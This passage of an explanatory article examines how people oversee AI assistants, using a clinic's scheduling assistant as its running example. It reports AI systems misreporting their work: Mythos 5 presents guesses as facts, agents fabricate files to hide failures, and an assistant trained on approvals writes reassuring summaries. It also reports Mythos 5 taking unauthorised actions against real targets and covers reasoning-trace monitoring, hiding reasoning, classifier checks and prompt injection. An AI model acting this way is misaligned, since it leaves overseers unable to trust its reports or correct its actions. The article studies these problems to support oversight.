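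The experiment shows that a trace can shape an answer, which is only part of faithfulness. A model could depend on every written step and still leave out the professor's opinion that led it to those steps. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Jia and Mu argue that a trace carries no signal on easy tasks, and that on hard ones the model acts on its errors before a monitor can intervene. The second claim seems too pessimistic for the clinic. If the assistant works on a draft calendar, someone can read the trace and find the false step before any patient gets a text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* is also more encouraging, reporting that checking traces for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only actions and outputs.

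As models improve, they can do more without writing anything down, so the defence applies to fewer tasks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional.

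Another reason to trust reasoning traces is weakening. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what their traces contained, which made it harder for them to hide anything. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that some common kinds of training can increase this control. OpenAI now expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

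Choosing a date for one wound check would take a person a minute or two. A current model can probably do it without writing out its reasoning, so the receptionist has little reason to assume that the model's written reasons produced the date. Planning 240 appointments around several staff calendars is more likely to require written reasoning, so that reasoning would deserve more attention.

### What readouts from inside the model can show

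A readout, such as a probe's estimate or a behaviour score, doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it raises the same question of whether it measures something that produced the output.

Suppose a probe on the clinic's assistant gives each visit an urgency reading, and the assistant almost never moves visits with high readings. The assistant might be using its estimate of urgency. Or the probe might be detecting the length of the patient's notes, which tend to be longer for urgent cases, while the assistant decides on some other basis. To find out, researchers can alter the model's activity to lower the reading, without changing the request, and see whether the assistant now moves the visit.

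Jia and Mu's experiment shows that probes can predict a model's behaviour without giving much control over it. They trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore a false step, correct it or follow it. The probes were right 75 percent of the time, well above the score from always guessing the most common outcome. But when the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction the probes had learned, its behaviour didn't change in any of 11,556 attempts, at any layer or strength. Pushing in eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the false step.

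The probes first appeared to be 99.9 percent accurate. But the labels partly reflected the kind of change Jia and Mu had made to each step, so the probes had learned to detect those edits as well as the model's behaviour. When Jia and Mu corrected the labels, accuracy fell to 75 percent.

The evidence for TalkTuner is stronger, because altering the chatbot's internal representation of its user nearly always changed its answers. However, those alterations used different probes from the ones that produce the dashboard's percentages.

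| Evidence for a readout | What an operator can reasonably believe | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts behaviour on cases like hers | It is a useful warning that a case needs checking | Whether the state it detects has any effect on the output |
| Altering that state changes behaviour as expected | The state can influence the output | Whether it decided this particular case, and what else did |
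| It predicts behaviour, but altering the state does nothing | It may still work as a warning | Whether the state is a by-product or the alteration was too crude |

The last row is uncertain because a model may store the same information in many places, so changing it in one place can have no effect on the output even if the information matters.

Prediction may be enough to warn people that an explanation is doubtful. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that had read the whole trace. Probes applied after the model had finished the trace did better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead translates the model's internal states into words at each token, and uses the results to detect where a trace starts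 to diverge from the model's computation. Either method could provide a warning, but a receptionist would need the supplier's help to run it.

Anthropic's audits of test awareness try to go beyond prediction by scoring each transcript from 1 to 10, as cheema explains. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the model registered the test without any visible effect on its actions. A score of 6 or more means that a judge found that the readouts connect this awareness to a particular choice. Such a connection is better evidence than awareness alone, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

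### The assistant's report and the log of its actions

When an assistant acts, its operator can also check its explanation against logs. Suppose the clinic's assistant reports, "I moved twelve visits, checked every patient's record and texted them all." Logs from the calendar, the records system and the text service show twelve calendar changes, nine opened records, eleven delivered texts and one that failed. The receptionist now knows that one patient hasn't heard about the change and that the assistant never opened three of the records.

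The log is firmer evidence than the assistant's report because separate software recorded each action as it happened. The report is text generated by a language model, and it can leave things out or present an intention as a completed action. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of 886 sessions from Anthropic's own use, describes Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Some models report more honestly than others. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported.

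A log has this advantage only if it is complete and the assistant can't edit it. A supplier's "activity log" made up of the assistant's summaries of its own work is just a longer self-report. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists verifiable logging among the safeguards that systems of AI agents will need before organisations use them in critical settings.

Even a perfect log is weaker evidence of why the assistant did something than of what it did. It may show that the assistant opened the hospital's discharge letter at 10.14 and rescheduled the wound check a minute later, but not whether the letter affected the new date. An assistant that read the letter but overlooked the ten-day instruction, one that gave the instruction too little weight and one that always puts short visits last could all leave the same entries, though each would need a different repair.

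The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem on a larger scale after Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a cybersecurity test. Investigators established that the model had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, but they needed further research to find out what those actions revealed about the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this research alongside the institute's own study. For example, recreating the situation showed that the model often mistook its targets for simulated ones.

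Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) think traces may help reveal a model's goals and reasons for acting, which its actions and final responses may not show. An operator can treat a reason stated in a trace as a prediction about the model's behaviour and test it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used consistency checks of this sort to test whether explanations matched a model's behaviour. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

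To test the assistant's explanation at the clinic, the supplier could copy Thursday's calendar and change only the length of the wound check, from ten minutes to forty. If "next free slot with the same doctor" is the real reason, and the slot is long enough for either visit, the date should stay the same. If the longer visit repeatedly moves to this week, the assistant is taking length into account, even though its explanation doesn't mention it.

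## What happens to operators as the assistant does more

Suppose the supplier improves the clinic's assistant until it makes only one serious mistake a month. The receptionist now spends her days approving good plans, and she has to notice the bad one after weeks in which nothing went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make an operator's remaining work harder in this way. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

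### The ironies of automation

Designers who consider people slow and unreliable automate everything they can. That leaves operators with the tasks designers couldn't automate, often the rare and difficult ones. Operators also get less practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. And when a person does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than usual.

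Operators' knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have their skills. The clinic's receptionist rescheduled patients herself for years and knows that a short visit after surgery can't wait. Her successor will start with the assistant already in place and may never learn this.

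Even a skilled operator needs to know what has been happening. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Telling operators to watch more carefully won't help much. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

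Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If the owners installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. The clinic's assistant might cope with a shortage of nurses by using up the spare evening slots, and the receptionist would notice the shortage only when an urgent patient needed a slot and none were left.

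### Losing track of the work

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose the assistant is moving 240 appointments. Perception is the receptionist seeing that a wound check has moved to the 19th. Comprehension is understanding that this is past the hospital's ten-day deadline. Projection is foreseeing that the patient will get a text at five o'clock and won't come in this week.

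In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested what happens to this awareness when software takes over the decisions. People worked on a car navigation task, alone or with a program that made some or all of the decisions. Then the program failed and they had to continue without it. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked alone, and their awareness had been lower. They could still report the facts on the screen but understood less of what they meant. People who had shared the decisions with the program lost less awareness.

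This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If so, a live view of the assistant's work will not keep the receptionist ready to take over. She might be able to recite the new dates without realising that one of them is dangerous.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to see whether the pattern held for other kinds of automation. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the clinic, that is the step from estimating each visit's urgency to proposing its new date.

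The meta-analysis tallied which results were statistically significant, so it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. It also predates assistants built on language models. The trade-off may still be worth making if an organisation gains more from hundreds of better routine days than it loses on one bad day.

### Approving without reading

Operators often oversee today's assistants through approval prompts, in which the assistant asks permission before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of its prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default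 in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 percent of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor give a coding task to 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

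The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, so an outside team has reason to repeat the experiment. But the result is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most of the danger.

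Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more dangerous mistakes in them, because some rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

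### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users still supervise the assistant, but they rely less on approvals and more on interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the assistant, and half of them last less than about 45 seconds.

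Anthropic interprets this as a change in people's strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something needs correcting. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The reasons for interrupting give this interpretation some support. The most common reason, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the person was following the work. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

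The increase in interruptions could also come from switching off the approval prompts, even if people were paying no more attention. Someone who approves each action can object before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. The comparison also depends on who kept using the product. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the assistant differently from the start.

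Neither rate measures how many bad actions people stopped, or whether they stopped them in time, so they can't be used to tell whether experienced users have less control or a better kind. The answer probably depends on the work. A programmer can interrupt after a bad edit and restore the old file, and gets more done by not approving every harmless edit. At the clinic, it is too late to interrupt once the assistant has texted 180 patients. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its wider sample of agent activity were irreversible, so supervision by interruption could work for most actions but fail for the most important ones.

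Someone also has to notice a problem before they can interrupt. In that wider sample, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so they were less involved where the work was hardest to follow. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more often as tasks get harder, but it can only ask about problems it has detected.

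### Do experts lose their skill?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects a patient's bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers could therefore compare how the same doctors performed without AI before and after they had grown used to it.

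The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

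| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in weeks when they also used it | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, and may have become less attentive because they were used to its help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect might disappear once the AI is permanently removed. The experienced doctors in their study also didn't find more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

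The Polish fall may have a cause other than lost skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the decline. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This also hints at another cause, although the difference was not statistically significant. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

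The Norwegian trial's results are also uncertain. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and by then they also had many months of ordinary practice behind them. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So it is reasonable to worry about deskilling in medicine, but nobody has established how common it is or how long it lasts.

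### Learning a job with an assistant already in place

People who start work alongside an assistant may never acquire the skills that experts can lose. Researchers have been able to study this in randomised experiments.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), some with an AI assistant and some without. All of them then took a quiz without help. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent (p = 0.01). The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill a person needs to supervise a programming assistant.

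Because participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not, the experiment provides good evidence that AI caused the average difference in this setting. The evidence about how best to use AI is weaker because participants chose their own approach. Those who handed their coding over to the assistant tended to score lowest, and those who engaged with its answers did better. The experiment also covers only one short task and a quiz. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), points out that it measures how AI affects learning something new, rather than how it affects programmers in general.

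Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an assistant while they studied, and those people later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. In trials with 1,222 people in total, unaided performance instead fell by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who had it produce the answer.

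A clinic could easily miss this kind of loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could ask AI for help in the middle phase, then worked alone. Their results with AI systematically overstated what they could do without it. Similarly, a new receptionist who produces excellent timetables with the assistant may struggle when it fails.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

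In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a plan, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent produces material faster than she can review it, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. As she does less of the work and thinking, she becomes less able to judge the next plan.

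Assistants add a danger that industrial plants didn't have. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions, and a careless approval can look the same as a careful one. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes 100 plans, of which 20 contain a harmful date. If its summary lists every urgent visit that has moved, the receptionist catches 12 of the bad plans and approves the other 88 plans. If the assistant reports only that everything went smoothly, she catches two and approves 98. The plans are equally bad in both cases, but a developer who counted approvals as successes would train the assistant to write the second summary. That would weaken her checks further and make the next round of approvals even less informative.

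This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than whether someone examined the action and found it correct. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict which actions its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those actions. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but the research doesn't show that the agents learned to do so from careless approvals.

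The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve actions without much scrutiny | Measured for coding prompts, mainly by a company that sells a coding assistant |
| People lose awareness when automation decides for them | Measured in experiments on older kinds of automation |
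| People learn less when AI does the work | Measured, but results differ between experiments |
| Experts lose skills they already had | One study suggests it and another found no loss |
| Long-term oversight of AI agents makes people worse at it | Inferred from the steps above |
| Careless approvals train assistants to discourage scrutiny | Inferred, and described in the paper as a potential feedback loop |

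The evidence also doesn't establish that overseeing itself causes the damage. Most of the studies concern people who stopped doing a task themselves, so lack of practice might explain their decline, and they might have declined just as much if they had spent the time on unrelated work. The distinction matters little if the clinic's receptionist now only oversees, but it would matter if the clinic were deciding whether she should keep rescheduling some patients herself.

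Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Experienced users have changed how they supervise Claude Code, which shows that people do adapt, but not whether they catch more mistakes. The Norwegian trial also supports this objection, since it found no lasting loss.

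Others expect better explanations, reasoning traces and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired person still has to read them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Experiments on explanations mostly support this.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will not need vigilant oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if those people no longer check properly. Mythos 5's attack on real targets during a test in July 2026 supports the first claim. The second depends on the feedback loop, which remains a prediction.

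### Letting machines do the routine checking

If people check badly, one response is to ask them to check less. Anthropic drew this conclusion and began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion about alarms in industrial plants.

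Anthropic explains that the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no on each action and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

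In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. A person who clicks through the same prompts as a good classifier therefore catches very little that the classifier misses. This is strong evidence for having machines do the routine checks, at least for clearly dangerous commands.

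Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. None of 720 such attempts succeeded in an outside evaluation of auto mode. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and if the repeats added little information, the true success rate could be as high as about 4 percent. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, "would love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem.

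Automatic checks still miss some cases where an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. In an earlier test on 52 real cases, the classifier let 17 percent through. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detected the danger but misclassified whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Anthropic called auto mode a step backwards for anyone who was carefully reviewing every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

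A safety check covers only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. Postponing a wound check by two weeks doesn't delete or leak any data and changes only the clinic's own calendar, so a classifier that looks for destructive commands would allow it. The clinic could write a rule about visits after surgery, but only if someone still knew that such visits were urgent. A classifier built on a model similar to the assistant's might also miss the same problems the assistant does.

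The same dispute arose over the Polish colonoscopy results. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that lost skill may not matter if AI finds more cancer overall, but that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Someone has to be able to recognise those mistakes and decide who is responsible for them.

Automated checking also changes when people get involved. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks are a sensible reason to involve the user, but by then she may have been doing something else for hours. She would have to work out what the agent had done in that time before she could judge its next command.

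## What an operator needs in order to stay in control

When automatic checks keep blocking Claude Code's agent, the work goes back to the user. Whether she can then do anything useful depends on her and her workplace as well as on the software. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

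- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. The clinic's receptionist can move the wound check before the patient gets a text.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each of her options would lead to. The receptionist knows that the hospital set a ten-day deadline.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. The receptionist is still reading properly at the 200th name.
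- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. The receptionist cares more about a bad date than about finishing by five.

On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If the assistant texted patients as soon as it picked a date, it would be unfair to blame the receptionist for a bad one. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

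Oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the job. A factory robot might need a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can overrule it and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, so a clinic has to work out how much time and information its receptionist needs.

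### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to do five things, listed as (a) to (e).

| Condition | Closest abilities in Article 14 | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; (e) intervene, or stop it in a safe state | How long the person has to do so |
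| Epistemic access | (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it; (c) interpret its output correctly | Understanding the system's input |
| Self-control | (b) remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system; (d) and (e) also require it | Exhaustion, boredom and other biases |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Motivation and conflicts of interest |

Ability (b) looks like the weakest protection. A receptionist can know about overreliance and still approve 240 dates without reading them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address two causes of overreliance, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Article 26(2) does require the organisation that uses a system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support.

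Article 14 does not apply yet. The amending law published on EUR-Lex postponed it, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The exemption for older systems also covers identical units that a supplier sells after the deadline, if it lawfully sold at least one before then.

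Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Before the Act was final, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues had complained in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that many of its terms lacked detail. For example, the Act requires suppliers to report a system's accuracy and limitations without specifying how thoroughly or by what method. Standards are supposed to fill such gaps, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers suppliers' quality management. The rest are still in development after two missed deadlines.

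The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk in the legal sense, so the clinic would be adopting these protections by choice.

### Power to change the outcome

Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button. An override available for only a split second is hardly better. Designers can give the operator real options before, during and after the assistant's work.

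**Limits set in advance.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval. The clinic could let the assistant move a visit by up to three weeks, but not cancel a visit or move it past a hospital deadline. Separate software should enforce these limits, because a language model can misinterpret a rule written into its instructions. Setting limits in advance is appealing when an assistant works faster than anyone can watch, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, report that nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically.

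**Editable plans.** The receptionist should be able to change both the dates in a plan and the reasons for them before the assistant acts on it. If she can only move visits, she will have to make the same correction next month. Editing also has drawbacks. In an experiment in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people planned missions with an AI that suggested routes. When the AI was always right, letting people interact more with its suggestions increased their workload and worsened their shared awareness of the situation. More interaction did seem to help them judge an unreliable AI.

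**Previews.** A calendar that shows the new dates before anyone commits to them follows Shneiderman's principles. An agent's preview should also show side effects, such as which patients will get a text and which free slots the nurse will lose.

A pause button should let an agent finish the current patient's case and then wait, which is one way to reach the "safe state" in Article 14. If the agent stopped halfway through a case, it could leave one date in the calendar and another on the patient's phone. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting the operator slow a system down, which gives her more time to take in its output.

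To undo a change, an operator needs a record of how things were before it, and the old state must still be available. When an assistant reschedules a batch of appointments, for example, the receptionist can't restore an old slot with a click if another patient has taken it. The software could hold the old slots open until she declares the batch final, but they would then stay empty for a few hours.

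**Confirmation for costly or irreversible actions.** If the assistant does the first 720 of its 960 steps in a draft, the receptionist only has to confirm the 240 texts. She could approve those in a few groups, which would mean a handful of prompts instead of 960. Faas and colleagues argue that someone who routinely approves every output "supplies no oversight at all". Mitchell and colleagues add that a prompt could offer a choice, such as Wednesday with the nurse or Friday with another doctor, instead of one proposal to accept or reject.

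Most of these controls are still only proposed as ways to catch mistakes. Sterz and colleagues expect intervention options to help, but say that many of their expectations need empirical research.

### Access to the relevant facts

Endsley, who studied how people lose track of automated work, distinguishes explainability from transparency. Slides from 2019 on the website of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, summarise the difference. Explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why something happened, and is separate from the system's actions. Transparency is live, covers whatever the operator needs to know about the system's state, and is part of the screen she works with.

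Suppose the receptionist asks at three o'clock why a visit has moved to June. The assistant can explain that the nurse had no free slots left in May. A live display would have shown the receptionist at eleven that those slots were running out, while she could still reserve some for urgent patients. The difference between a live display and a later explanation matters most when there is little time. A driver whose car is changing lanes can't stop to read a justification, though an investigator may want one afterwards.

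Another reason for live displays, according to the slides, is that developers may update a learning system every day or week. An operator who learned how it worked in a training course can't assume it still works that way.

Researchers often divide such displays into three levels, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes:

| Level | What the display shows | At the clinic |
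|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals and proposed actions | "Moving May's visits. Next: 30 blood pressure checks." |
| 2 | The reasons for them | "Wound check placed first: surgery on 28 April, hospital deadline 8 May." |
| 3 | Expected results and their uncertainty | "Nurse slots will probably run out today. Up to nine visits could miss their deadlines." |

Experiments on these displays are more encouraging than those on explanations of single answers. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people managed uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. Greater transparency helped them use the advice more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Earlier reviews found that transparency could bring this benefit without slowing decisions or increasing perceived workload.

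The benefit of transparency isn't certain. *Transparent Automated Advice* cites some studies that found no improvement and others in which people became less accurate because they agreed with the automation too readily. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, covers 17 studies. Nine measured situation awareness, which improved in some and did not change in the others. In one study, it improved for operators in a nuclear control room who got spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing.

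In the mission-planning experiment, the most useful display showed the information about the surroundings that the AI had used to plan its routes. People with this display worked harder, but they relied less on bad suggestions, and the team performed better when the AI was unreliable. The extra work may have been part of the benefit, because people were examining the situation themselves.

That could also explain why these displays did better than many written explanations. An operator can compare a map of obstacles with the suggested route, whereas a paragraph in favour of the route mostly gives her a reason to accept it. But the experiments used narrow tasks and automation whose displayed reasons were presumably accurate, and a language model's stated reasons may not be. The clinic's display should therefore take dates, deadlines and free slots directly from the clinic's records, not from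 the assistant's description of them.

### Attention and skill

An operator with good controls and good information can still miss a mistake if she accepts the assistant's answer before thinking about the case. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score anchors the judge, who is then more likely to notice evidence that fits it and to conclude that the risk is high.

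Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of it in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. One version had people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third let them choose whether to see it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

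The apartment-price experiments also support this, since people who estimated every price first were not misled by seeing the model's weights. But if the receptionist had to choose her own date for all 240 patients, the assistant would save her almost no time. She could do this for just a few of the visits where a mistake would cause the most harm. The clinic would also have to object if the supplier removed this step because customers complained about it.

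Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways to protect an overseer's attention and skill, drawn mainly from earlier research on people and automation. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | At the clinic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training with system errors | New staff practise on old plans that contain bad dates | Tested in process control, where it can help people spot errors later |
| Review in batches | The receptionist sees all the changes to one week together | A proposal for agents, though Claude Code users do seem to read whole plans more closely than single prompts |
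| Planted errors | Software adds a few wrong dates to a draft and records which ones she finds | Useful for measuring attention; its effect on later attention to an assistant is unproven |
| Breaks and rotation | She swaps tasks with a colleague after half an hour of checking | A proposal for agents, in line with older findings on how briefly people can watch an uneventful display |
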